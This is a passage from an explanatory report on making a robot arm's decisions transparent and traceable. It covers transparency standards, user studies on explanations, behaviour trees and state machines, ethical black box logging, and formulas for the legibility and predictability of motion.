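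Winfield and colleagues treat the groups as independent and want an ethical risk assessment to guide the choice of level for each. They did not intend the scale to require the highest level for every group, though it could be read that way. An assessor could check that requirement, apart from the undefined level for users. But it would force nextVac to build a question-answering function into a vacuum cleaner, and an arm could meet it without a light to show its next action.

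The most sensible reading is that each group should get as much information as it can use. This fits Parliament's own clause on explanations at different levels for different people. It is also testable, because a group has as much as it can use when more information no longer improves what its members do with it. Workers use the information to predict what the arm will do, so an assessor could give half of them an extra display and see whether they predict it better than the rest. Under the same rule, certifiers and investigators may be owed a great deal of information, including source code.

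It is risky to let the manufacturer decide what information other people can use. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Robots and Transparency*, reproduce a list of what different parties want from transparency, adapted from the researcher Adrian Weller. Users want to understand a decision and perhaps to challenge it. The company that deploys the system may want them to feel comfortable enough to keep using it, or to buy something. A company with that motive could easily conclude that workers need only a reassuring green tick. The best protection is to write down the reason for omitting each level, as in the nextVac example, and to run tests with actual workers.

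### When more information stops helping

The most practical objection to transparency is overload. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested it with 25 people who steered a robot arm by joystick, while software guessed which object each person wanted and helped to move the arm towards it. The arm's command was a weighted mix of the two:

u = (1 − α)·u_h + α·u_r

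Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the software's, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that increases with the software's confidence in its guess. When a confident guess is wrong, the arm pulls away from where the person is steering.

Participants shelved groceries and sorted recycling, with and without feedback about the software's guess of their goal. The feedback came on a tablet or through headphones, and gave either the top guess alone or the top guess with alternatives and confidence scores. With all four kinds of feedback, the guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often. The software was the same throughout, so the gain came from people steering differently once they knew what it had guessed.

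The rich versions did no better than the sparse ones on either measure. In the sorting task, where the table was cluttered, only the sparse visual display significantly raised trust, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. Just over half the participants preferred the rich visual display for shelving, but only 16% did for sorting. One participant found the rich spoken version "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". With 25 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the extra detail. Participants were also steering the arm, unlike the worker at the bench. So the evidence for showing the robot's goal is stronger than the evidence against showing more detail.

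In another experiment, explanations brought no clear benefit. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) analysed 104 responses to an online survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants read three scenarios for each machine and received no explanation of its action, a full one, or a shorter contrastive one, which covers only why the machine did one thing instead of another. In an example from the paper, a software agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague is not in her office, while the contrastive explanation of why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's has two.

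Neither full nor contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less likely to believe that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both machines. Winikoff suggests that length or complexity may have put people off. But the survey measured opinions about written scenarios, and someone who trusts a robot less can still be better at predicting what it will do.

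A contrastive explanation suits the workbench because this arm has only two actions. Winikoff suggests that people may like such explanations less when they had a different alternative in mind. But when the arm goes to the bin, the worker almost certainly wants to know why it didn't bring them the part, and "hands busy" answers that.

Overload is a reason to limit what people see while they work, but not to limit a log that only an investigator opens. Designers can also choose when to show information. Felzmann and colleagues cite a proposal by Huang and others to show users only how a robot acts in critical states, where its choice of action matters. A robot arm designed this way might display a reason only when it goes to the bin. However, a blank display would then look the same as a broken one.

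### Secrets, illusions and misplaced trust

Transparency about a robot can also compromise the privacy of the people around it. Winfield and colleagues note that some of RoboTED's explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. At the workbench, a log of every "hands busy" decision would also show how fast the worker assembles pumps, which a supervisor might want to know.

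The usual solution is to give different user groups different levels of access, as Felzmann and colleagues recommend under the term "differentiated access". The worker could see the current reason on the display, an investigator could open the log after an accident, and the supervisor could see neither the log nor the images. This works only if the plant enforces it. Deleting camera images early would protect the worker better, but might destroy the evidence that the camera misidentified a glove as a tool.

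Tiered access also resolves most of the concern about trade secrets. A competitor might learn a lot from the training data, but a certifier can examine it under a confidentiality agreement, and the worker doesn't need it. Security concerns are harder to resolve because, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledge, secrecy is often a first line of defence. They want transparency assessments closely tied to security standards, and suggest that a system can disclose which methods protect sensitive information. A manufacturer should not be able to use trade secrets or security as a reason to hide a limit that affects safety. If the camera often misses hands in black gloves, the worker has to know, even if this might embarrass the manufacturer or help a saboteur.

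Some researchers think transparency can make a robot worse to interact with. Felzmann and colleagues summarise three arguments by Kerstin Fischer:

- Transparency can destroy the illusion that a robot is like a person, which helps people to interact with it smoothly.
- People who learn about a robot's advanced abilities may assume that it also has the basic ones.
- Information about basic abilities can lead to unwanted conclusions about what else the robot can do.

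The first argument may have some merit for a companion robot, but a designer who relies on it has to defend maintaining an illusion, possibly with a vulnerable user. Deceptive designs that exploit such users are against the British research council's principles of robotics, which Winfield and colleagues cite. An industrial arm creates little illusion to maintain, but the second argument does apply to it. A worker who reads "hands busy" might assume that the arm also recognises a hand covered in glue, so the training should cover what the camera can't detect.

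Explanations can also fail to correct misplaced trust. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people videos of a household healthcare robot telling a fictional user to take medication at 4 pm, when the user remembered the time as 5 pm. In the less transparent version, the robot only repeated its information, while in the more transparent one it cited records of a change made on an iPad through the family's shared account.

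The records changed how people explained the conflict. Half of those who saw the less transparent robot thought the user was most likely at fault, for example by forgetting, compared with 22% of those who saw the more transparent one. The share who suspected that someone else had changed the information rose from under 5% to 35% with the more transparent robot. But 52 of the 88 people who saw that robot still chose 4 pm, compared with 61 of 88 who saw the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants were judging a video, and nobody told them which time was right. Even so, the robot's explanation gave many of them a reason for doubt that they did not act on. A robot that displays a doubtful record should also offer a way to act on it, such as a button to call the pharmacist.

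Felzmann and colleagues conclude from findings like these that the value of transparency depends on the robot, the task and the people. They see strong ethical and legal grounds for transparency, but do not think more is always desirable for users. Much of their evidence was thin because they relied heavily on one 2018 workshop, where some papers had no empirical results yet. The later experiments support their main point, since the benefit of transparency depended on what people saw and what they were doing.

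### A specification for the workbench

Felzmann and colleagues turned their argument into a checklist for developers, which has five steps:

1. Identify the general transparency obligations, using a map of how personal data is collected, transferred, processed, stored and erased.
2. Identify the people involved, what they already know, what they need to know, and any impairments that affect how they take in information.
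3. Adapt the information to each group, including its medium and who has access to it.
4. Test it with users by tracking whether they use it, how they behave, what they understand and whether they are satisfied.
5. Show users which transparency functions exist and let them choose among them.

At the workbench, the designer might find in the second step that some workers read little English, and would then replace the words "hands busy" with a picture in the third. Because the checklist grew out of data protection law, its first step maps data and not movements, so the designer also has to list every action the arm can take and what triggers it. In the fourth step, behaviour should count for more than satisfaction. Winikoff's participants did not consistently prefer contrastive explanations, although these led to more trust than full ones.

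The result might be the specification below. The chosen levels and the one-second warning are invented for illustration.

| Audience | Level | What the arm must provide | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 and 3, plus an advance signal | A manual, a display with the reason for the last action, and a light that changes at least one second before the arm moves | The worker has to predict the next action and notice when the camera is wrong |
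| Safety certifier | 3, plus training data details | Test documents, a simulation of the arm and its rules, and a list of the gloves and lighting in the training images | The choice of action depends on a trained network |
| Accident investigator | 4 | A log of the camera image, the network's output, the chosen action and the colour the light actually showed | Without the network's output, nobody could tell why the arm chose wrongly |
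| Bystanders | 2 | A sign facing the aisle that shows the arm's reach, the camera and what it stores | They have no training and may be in the picture |

The sign is the cheapest item. In *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) put up similar explanation signs, based on IEEE 7001, around a robot sales assistant in a mock hardware store.

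The log has to include the light's measured colour because the light can silently stick on blue. If the log held only the controller's command, it would show white, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that the worker had ignored the signal.

The designer also has to justify the omissions. The worker gets no simulation and no "what if" function, because the worker can see both of the arm's actions in a supervised hour at the bench. That reason would no longer hold if the arm later learned a dozen tasks. Investigators get no visualisation tools, since each log entry describes one short movement. Certifiers don't get the source code by default, though a national authority can still demand it under the Machinery Regulation.

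None of this binds the manufacturer until someone requires it, a gap that Wachter and colleagues identified in 2017. IEEE 7001 defines the tools that Parliament left undefined, but it is voluntary and gives the worker no right to any level of transparency. IEEE-USA suggests considering a transparency specification before a system is developed or bought. A plant could write the table into its purchase contract and refuse an arm that falls short. The worker is not a party to that contract and would depend on the plant to enforce it.

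## Writing and recording the robot's program so that decisions can be traced

Under its specification, the workbench arm must give the worker a reason for each action and keep a log of how it chose that action for accident investigators. Whether the manufacturer can provide these depends largely on how its programmers write the software that selects actions. Parliament's 2017 request for tracing tools at the design stage was sensible, because it is hard to extract reasons later from a program written without them.

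### Five ways to write the same choice

The programmers could write the choice between the worker's hand and the bin as a state machine. This is a set of states, such as "carrying to worker" and "carrying to bin", joined by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with the event that moves the robot from one state to the next. The arrows leaving the current state show what might happen next.

A behaviour tree is a hierarchy of conditions and actions that the software runs through from the top many times a second. It comes from the video game industry, where developers used it for characters that the player doesn't control. A reactive plan, which is closely related, lists the robot's drives in order of priority, each with a condition that releases it. The robot follows the highest-priority drive whose condition holds.

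With a planner, programmers supply goals and rules, and the software works out the order of actions. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) describes one kind, the hierarchical task network. The planner uses rules with stated preconditions to break a large task into smaller ones, until only actions the robot can execute remain. A reader can trace each action back to the task it serves.

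A learned policy has no such parts, and none of the numbers in its file means "hands busy".

Behaviour trees are less readable than their reputation suggests. In a controlled experiment with end users, Swaib, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines*, found a negligible difference between behaviour trees and state machines in rated comprehensibility, and state machines scored slightly higher on usability. Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, prefer trees for complex tasks but concede that an operator can foresee a state machine's next step more easily. In a tree, a condition near the top can interrupt any action, so operators need more training.

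The size of the diagram also matters. By Iovino and colleagues' rule of thumb, a tree with M actions has about 7M − 1 boxes and lines. A state machine that can recover from disturbances has about 5M + 4, plus M − 1 for each action that must be able to interrupt all the others, such as recharging. For ten actions, the tree has about 69 boxes and lines, while the state machine has about 54 with no interrupting actions, 63 with one and 72 with two. The tree is therefore smaller only when at least two of the ten actions must be able to interrupt all the others.

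Behaviour trees have a more practical advantage for anyone tracing a decision. According to *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026), the most common software library for robot behaviour trees keeps the plan in a text file, while most state-machine tools define states and transitions directly in code. With the plan in a text file, an assessor can compare two versions of it in minutes.

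### One decision, tick by tick

A small behaviour tree for the workbench arm, once it has picked up a part, might look like this:

```
Fallback
 ├─ Sequence: Hand in path? → Stop and flash red
 ├─ Sequence: Hands free? → Light blue → Carry to worker → Release
 └─ Sequence: Light white → Carry to bin → Release
```

Engineers call each run through the tree a tick. At every tick, each node the software reaches returns Success, Failure or Running. A condition, marked here with a question mark, returns Success or Failure at once. An action returns Running until it finishes.

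A sequence works through its children from left to right and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. It succeeds only if they all succeed. A fallback node also takes its children in order (here from top to bottom), but it stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running, and fails only if they all fail. The fallback node chooses between branches and is different from the arm's safety fallback, which is the controlled stop.

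Suppose the software ticks the tree ten times a second (an invented rate) and the worker is holding a screwdriver when the arm picks up a part.

| Tick | Hand in path? | Hands free? | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | Failure | Turns the light white and sets off for the bin |
| 2–13 | Failure | Failure | Continues to the bin |
| 14 | Failure | Success | Turns the light blue and swings towards the worker |
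| 20 | Success | Not checked | Stops and flashes red |

At tick 14 the worker had put down the screwdriver and was holding out an empty hand. The software rechecks "Hands free?" at every tick, so the arm changed its destination mid-movement. This is how the corridor problem arises, in which the arm and the worker keep adjusting to each other. A careful reader could have found this problem in the tree before anyone built the arm.

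Iovino and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot has to fetch a cube and deliver it. If the programmer puts two conditions in the wrong order, the robot drives to the delivery point first and then sets off to get the cube. As soon as it moves, it is no longer at the delivery point, so it turns back, and it can repeat this forever.

The workbench programmers could fix their tree by storing the choice when the arm picks up the part and checking the stored choice instead of the hands, but the diagram would then no longer show everything the arm's movement depends on. A related problem is that shared stored values make a tree's branches depend on one another, which is why Iovino and colleagues discourage them. In a state machine, the programmer would simply leave out the arrow from "carrying to bin" to "carrying to worker". For an arm with two actions, a state machine may well be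 the better design.

The five designs also differ in how they can answer a question about a decision:

| Design | "Why did it stop?" | "What would it have done if the hands had been free?" |
|---|---|---|
| State machine | The event on the arrow into the stopped state | Follow the arrow for that event, if there is one |
| Behaviour tree | The condition whose result changed at that tick | Change the condition and run the tick again |
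| Reactive plan | The drive that took over and the reading that released it | Change the reading and go down the priorities again |
| Planner | The precondition that no longer held | Change the fact and plan again |
| Learned policy | Only the inputs and the output at that moment | Change the image and run the network again |

A learned policy can therefore answer many "what if" questions, although it offers no readable reason for the answer.

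A readable tree can also have unreadable parts. At the workbench, a neural network evaluates "Hands free?" from a camera image. If it misclassifies a black glove as a tool, the tree will correctly show "hands busy" as the reason the robot went to the bin, even though the worker's hands are empty. An engineer can easily locate the error with the tree, but still has to work out why the network made it.

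### The R5 robot and its plan display

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether onlookers understand a robot better when they can watch its program at work. They used R5, a cheap tracked robot that searches a pen for people. Its reactive plan has six drives, from highest to lowest priority: sleeping to save the battery, protecting the motors, scanning ahead while moving, detecting humans, avoiding obstacles and roaming. A screen showed the plan as a diagram and highlighted each drive as it became active.

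In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot online, 23 of them with the plan display and 22 without. In the second, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself, and the researchers switched the display on or off for parts of each day. Participants then described what the robot was doing and why. One researcher, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 6.

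The display raised the average score from 1.86 to 3.39 for the video and from 1.89 to 3.52 for the live robot. That is a large effect for a diagram that nobody had explained to the participants, but those who saw it still got little more than half the marks. One of them, who had a science or engineering degree, wondered whether the robot was about to throw something into a bucket. Among the live observers, 89% of those with the display said they understood the robot's objective, compared with 50% of those without it, so some people probably overestimated their understanding. The questions were about what the robot was doing, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could predict its next move.

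The ABOD3 display was also meant for programmers. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) describes how parts of the plan glow when the robot uses them and then slowly dim, so users can briefly see which parts the robot has just used. Users can hide the detailed branches and replay a recorded log beside a video of the robot.

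In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had the robot speak its plan steps aloud, and found that this improved people's understanding about as much as showing the plan on a screen. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) used a phone app to show the plan beside the robot in the camera view. They report that more people with the app than without it would trust such a robot at home, but they found no difference in how many would feel safe interacting with it. The paper is inconsistent about which group had the app, so the result deserves little weight.

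A more recent version is for robots that people can't see. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap* (Zhao, Duggi and Yuan, 2026), one robot fetched objects from another room while a second robot stayed with the user. In one of two conditions, the second robot announced what the first was doing, using simple states such as "searching", "grasping" and "recovering". All 30 participants tried both conditions, and 83% preferred the announcements. With the announcements, the share of time they spent looking towards something relevant to the task rose from 15.8% to 84.6%, and the task did not take significantly longer.

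In the announced condition, the robot also asked the user whether to try again when a grasp failed. Zhao and colleagues treat the announcements as the only difference between the conditions, but participants may have liked having a say as much as having the information. The rise in attention is also less impressive if the second robot's own progress screen counted as relevant to the task.

### Generating answers to "why" questions

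A live display shows what is active now, but the worker may have other questions. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that answers questions about a controller's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions in different situations. The system works for hand-written logic and for policies learned by trial and error, including neural networks.

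The programmer first supplies a vocabulary of yes-or-no statements about the situation, such as "the hands are free". The system then records which action the controller takes in each situation. To answer "When do you use the bin?", it collects all the situations in which the robot used the bin. It then finds the shortest combination of statements that is true in those situations and false in the others, and puts it into a sentence such as "I use the bin when the hands are not free." To answer "Why didn't you hand me the part?", it compares the current situation with those in which the robot does hand over parts, and reports the difference.

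This method can summarise a controller that nobody can read, but only in the words the programmer chose. If the vocabulary has no statement about gloves, the system can't report that black gloves send the part to the bin. The summary also describes a pattern in past behaviour, which might not be the cause of a particular action.

Later researchers tried to make the answers shorter and more causal. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) describes software that generates contrastive explanations of a robot's choices. In an online study with 100 participants, the explanations improved understanding and trust and reduced mental effort. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) proposes instead that people watch demonstrations of a robot's behaviour, some deliberately poor, and explain the policy to themselves.

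*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes software that answers questions of the form "Why A and not B?" about robots that use behaviour trees. The software saves snapshots of the tree and the situation as the robot works. It builds a causal model by combining the tree's structure with a description of what each action and condition reads and changes. It then searches for changes to one or more values in the model that would have produced B.

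In their example, a robot runs a memory exercise and ends it early. The explanation is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. For the workbench, the same method could produce this explanation: "The part went to the bin because the camera classed your hands as busy. If it had classed them as free, the arm would have handed you the part." This is better than "hands busy" because the worker learns that the judgement came from a camera.

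### When a fluent explanation is wrong

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the action. Love and colleagues tested whether their software's explanations were faithful by running a simulated robot twice, with one value changed in the second run. If the robot behaved differently, they used the software to explain why, and checked whether the explanation included the changed value as a reason.

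In 1,800 comparisons with randomly generated trees, the change altered the behaviour 687 times, and the software found the changed value in all of those cases, in under half a second. It also succeeded in all 196 usable comparisons for the memory exercise, which has a tree of 33 nodes. But there it returned almost ten explanations on average and as many as 37, and a long list is likely to contain the right answer. The software also had a correct description of the simulated world. Love and colleagues point out that it can miss causes if that description is incomplete, and no description of a real workbench would be perfect.

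A large language model given a tree and a log can write a convincing explanation of a decision, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what the tree did. Love and colleagues cite a user study in which people found explanations from language models less understandable and less trustworthy than ones from a fixed template.

Decisions are harder to trace in vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take in camera images and an instruction in words and output motor commands. Engineers can inspect the exact inputs and outputs, the training data if the maker shares it, and the activity inside the network. They may be able to tell from that activity whether the network has detected a hand in the image, but this would not prove that the hand affected the robot's movement.

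Some learned policies also produce text, such as "next, put the part in the bin". *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) focuses on telling people what a robot is doing and how, so that they can infer the reason themselves. This is a more modest aim than explaining why, and probably a safer one, because a worker can check a statement about the next action within a second or two but can hardly ever check one about a cause.

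The text a network produces to explain a movement may not give the real reason for it. The network may generate the text and the movement side by side from the same image, so that neither causes the other. If it learned to explain itself from human examples, it will tend to produce what a person would write. A person would write "hands busy" when an arm goes to the bin, so the network may write that too, even if it was reacting to black gloves. A separate model that comments on the robot has even less access to the cause.

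Engineers can apply Love and colleagues' test to a network by editing its inputs. Suppose they take 200 recorded images from the workbench and change one thing in each, such as the colour of the gloves or the tool in the worker's hand. Suppose also that the edit changes the arm's action in 60 cases, and that the explanation mentions the edited item in 45 of those. The explanation is then faithful in 75% of the cases where the action changed, and in the other 15 the worker would get a wrong reason. The engineers should allow only one reason per explanation, because a list of everything in the picture would score 100%.

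If the network generates its text before the arm moves, engineers can also test whether the text affects the movement. They replace "hands busy" with "hands free", keep the image the same and see where the arm goes. If the arm still goes to the bin every time, the text has no influence on that choice, and the manufacturer should not show it to the worker as a reason.

### What the recorder has to keep

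These methods can explain a past accident only if someone stored the data from that time. In 2017, Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard.

The recorder in the draft stores one record about the robot, one about the contents of the log, and a long series of records about the robot's operation. These can include sensor readings, each motor's target and actual positions, camera images, spoken or typed commands, and a decision code with a reason. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. According to the draft, a robot that used the recorder to answer its user's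 questions would break this rule. The workbench display should therefore get its reasons from the controller.

Each operational record includes the recorder's time and the robot's time, in case the two clocks differ, and a checksum to detect changes to the data. In the draft's sample log, a command to start the robot has a time stamp almost eleven seconds earlier than the record before it. This is presumably a copying error, but in a real log it could lead an investigator to put the events in the wrong order.

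A manufacturer could follow the draft and still build a robot whose decisions can't be traced, because recording the decision and its reason is optional. Recording the robot's version number is also optional, and there is no dedicated field for the version of its software or neural network. The draft suggests recording data from motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, and camera images at intervals of ten seconds or longer. That might be often enough for a slow social robot, but the workbench arm could complete a whole movement between two records.

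The arm might need the following recorder, in which all the rates are invented:

| What to log | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The camera image and the network's output | At each choice, and when "Hands free?" or "Hand in path?" changes | To see what the network received and how it classed it |
| The result of every node in the tree, and any stored choice | Every tick, ten times a second | To identify the branch that controlled the arm |
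| Commanded and measured positions of the joints | 100 times a second | To separate a wrong choice from a faulty movement |
| Commanded and measured colour of the light | At every change | To detect a light that has stuck |
| Checksums of the program, the tree and the network, and the settings | At start-up, after every update and with each choice | To identify exactly what was running |
| A signal that the recorder and each sensor are working | Every second | To distinguish a zero reading from missing data |

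All the log entries should use timestamps from the same clock. If the camera's clock is a third of a second ahead, the log may show the worker reaching out after the arm turned, even though the worker moved first.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. An arm that handles a part every 20 seconds makes 1,440 choices in an eight-hour shift, and saving a 0.3-megabyte image for each choice takes about 430 megabytes. Images of the worker need restricted access, which the specification already provides.

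To replay a decision, an engineer loads the logged versions of the program, the tree and the network, and feeds in the stored image. The network should return the output in the log, and the tree should select the same branch. Once both match, the engineer can change "Hands free?" to find out what the arm would have done otherwise. If the replay gives a different result, the log is missing something that affected the choice, such as a setting, a random number or the timing of a sensor message. A network can also give slightly different outputs on different hardware, which may reverse a close decision, so the manufacturer should keep a controller of the original type.

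### A staged accident

In February 2024, volunteers in Bristol acted out a warehouse accident involving an exoskeleton, a powered suit that helps the wearer lift loads. Two investigators who did not know the script then tried to reconstruct the accident from interviews and data from an ethical black box (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024, *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*).

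In the story, the wearer, Paul, scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul keeps working alone, and a box falls on his face. He claims the suit stopped responding. The recorder stored 12 values once a second: readings from muscle sensors, the resulting commands, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

The investigators found that all the values had dropped to zero at the time of the second accident and concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power. This was correct, because disconnecting the suit was part of the script. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, but an unplanned fault had kept the recorder from capturing any data from the muscle sensors.

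Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss. Later in the paper they acknowledge that a record full of zeros could also mean the recorder had failed, and they recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is switched on and working. The later view is more convincing, since the investigators got the right answer partly because Paul's account supported it.

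They also struggled to interpret the data. Neither was an expert on exoskeletons, and they asked for a tool that could plot the values over time or play them back, much as ABOD3 does for R5. They would have liked to read the log before the interviews to ask better questions, but they also saw a danger in this, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

The draft standard makes misinterpretation more likely by letting the manufacturer or operator define the decision codes. An entry such as "0020" is useless if the company has closed and nobody kept the list of what the codes mean. The workbench manufacturer should store this list in the recorder, with a plain-language name for every node in the tree.

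A software update can make a decision impossible to trace even when the log looks complete. Suppose the manufacturer installs a new network to improve glove detection, but the recorder stores only the version of the main program. On Wednesday the arm hits a worker's hand. On Friday the manufacturer installs a corrected network, and the following week an investigator replays Wednesday's image on it. The corrected network recognises the hand, so the investigator wrongly concludes that the camera software worked and that the light or the worker was at fault. The records that the Machinery Regulation requires might not help if the manufacturer has classed the camera software's decision as a production matter.

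The plant can look for such gaps by staging a harmless accident before a real one happens. An engineer could put a foam hand in a black glove on the bench, let the arm make a mistake, and give the log to a colleague who has never worked on the arm. If the colleague can't work out by the end of the day what the camera captured, which branch ran and which network was installed, the recorder needs improving.

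## Measuring whether people can predict the robot

An investigator with a good recorder can work out why the workbench arm went to the bin, but the log doesn't show whether the worker could tell, a second beforehand, that the arm was going there. An assessor has to compare what people expect the arm to do with what it does to find that out. Engineers can estimate this by applying a formula to the planned motion, or they can stop the motion partway and ask people where they think the arm is going.

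### Inferring the motion and inferring the goal

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, wrote the two opposite inferences behind predictability and legibility as probabilities, in which the bar means "given":

- Predictability: P(motion | goal)
- Legibility: P(goal | motion so far)

Both need a model of the observer. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and they measure inefficiency with a cost C, such as path length. They score a motion's predictability as exp(−C), so people most expect the motion with the lowest C, and each extra unit of C makes a motion about 2.7 times less likely.

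An observer who doesn't know the goal can work backwards and ask which goal would make the motion so far look efficient. If the observer assumes that the arm will finish by the shortest route, the probability of a goal G is proportional to:

P(G) · exp(−detour)

detour = length so far + shortest distance left to G − shortest distance from the start to G

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the arm moved. The detour is how far out of its way the arm would have gone if it were heading for G.

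### Two paths to the bin

Suppose the arm's gripper starts at (0, 0), the bin is at A (−3, 9.54) and the worker's hand is at B (3, 9.54). One unit is 10 centimetres, so each goal is a metre away. Before the arm moves, the observer has no reason to expect one goal more than the other.

The straight path to the bin is 10 units long. After moving 4 units along it, the gripper is 6 units from the bin, so the detour for the bin is 4 + 6 − 10 = 0. The gripper is 7.10 units from the worker's hand, so the detour for the hand is 4 + 7.10 − 10 = 1.10. The two weights are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−1.10) = 0.33, so the observer gives the bin a probability of 1/1.33, or 0.75.

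Suppose the gripper first swings out to (−3, 3.5) and then goes straight to the bin. At the bend it has travelled 4.61 units and has 6.04 left to the bin or 8.51 to the hand. The detours are 0.65 and 3.12, the weights are 0.52 and 0.04, and the probability of the bin is 0.92. But the path is 10.65 units long instead of 10. An observer who already knows the arm is going to the bin would consider this path only exp(−0.65), or about 0.52, times as likely as the straight one.

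Part of the difference between 0.75 and 0.92 arises because the gripper has travelled further by the time it reaches the bend. A fairer comparison uses equal distances:

| Units travelled | Probability of the bin, straight path | Probability of the bin, bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 4.61 (the bend) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When the robot moves at half a metre per second, the observer is 89% sure after 0.8 seconds on the bent path and after 1.2 seconds on the straight one. The bent movement takes only 0.13 seconds longer in total. That delay is worthwhile for a worker deciding whether to reach, because the worker can be equally sure 0.4 seconds sooner.

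Habit can cancel the benefit. If nine in ten parts have gone to the worker's hand, the observer starts with odds of 9 to 1 against the bin. After 4 units of the straight path, the probability of the bin is only 0.25, and it is still only 0.57 at the bend of the other path. This may be why, after a long run of hand-overs, the worker reaches out even when the arm is plainly going elsewhere.

The results also depend on how strictly people expect the robot to be efficient. If they weigh each unit of detour half as much, the 0.75 falls to 0.63, and if they weigh it twice as much, it rises to 0.90. An assessor has to estimate this strictness from people's answers rather than assume it.

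According to the formula, a wider swing is always more legible. If the path bends through (−6, 3.5), the probability of the bin reaches 0.98 at the bend, although this path is only a fortieth as likely as the straight one. But *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that, with real observers, legibility increased only as long as the path wasn't too surprising. Beyond that limit, people became confused and less confident about the robot's intent. The formula allows only two explanations, that the robot is heading for the bin or for the hand, while a person can also suspect a fault or wonder what kind of robot this is.

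An early signal also does harm if the controller then changes the destination. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, point out that engineers can use models of an observer's beliefs to deceive as well as inform. An arm that swings towards the bin and then turns to the worker has much the same effect as deception, though nobody intended it.

### Scoring whole motions and whole plans

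Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose a predictability score for a complete motion:

M_pred = (1/N) · log p_H(motion | goal, context)

Here they divide the motion into N steps, and p_H is a model of what people expect. The score is the average log-likelihood per step, and a higher score means the motion matches expectations more closely. To score legibility, they average the probability of the true goal over the whole motion, giving more weight to the early part. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 at 2, 4, 6 and 8 units, the straight path to the bin scores 0.74 and the bent path scores 0.84.

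An average score can hide a single, very unexpected movement. Suppose a motion has 100 steps, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 99 of them and 0.001 to the other, a sudden lunge. The score is −0.173. A motion without a lunge gets the same score if every step has a probability of 0.84, but no worker would find the two equally predictable. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials, and want evaluations to report rare and extreme behaviour. The simplest way is to report the least expected step alongside the average.

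Estimating p_H is the difficult part because nobody can look up what people expect. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations of motions that people would choose or endorse, and fitting a statistical model to them. They then refine the model with evidence from use. They multiply each motion's probability by the chance that a person lets it run without stepping in, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.

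For example, 70% of workers' demonstrations might bring the part in from above and 30% from the side. If workers allow 60% of the arm's approaches from above and 95% of those from the side without stepping in, the products are 0.42 and 0.285, which rescale to probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40. The estimate is still a proxy, as Pagliarani and colleagues acknowledge. A worker may step in because the arm is slow rather than surprising, and demonstrations from one plant may not suit staff at another.

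An arm may also have several actions to perform in an order of its own choosing, such as taking parts from a tray. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define the "t-predictability" of such a plan. It is the probability that an observer who knows the overall task and has seen the first t actions will correctly infer all the rest:

P_t = P(remaining actions | start, goal, first t actions)

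The calculation divides exp(−β · cost) for the actual remainder by the sum of the same expression over every possible way to finish. β is how strictly people expect efficiency, and it was 1 in the two-path example.

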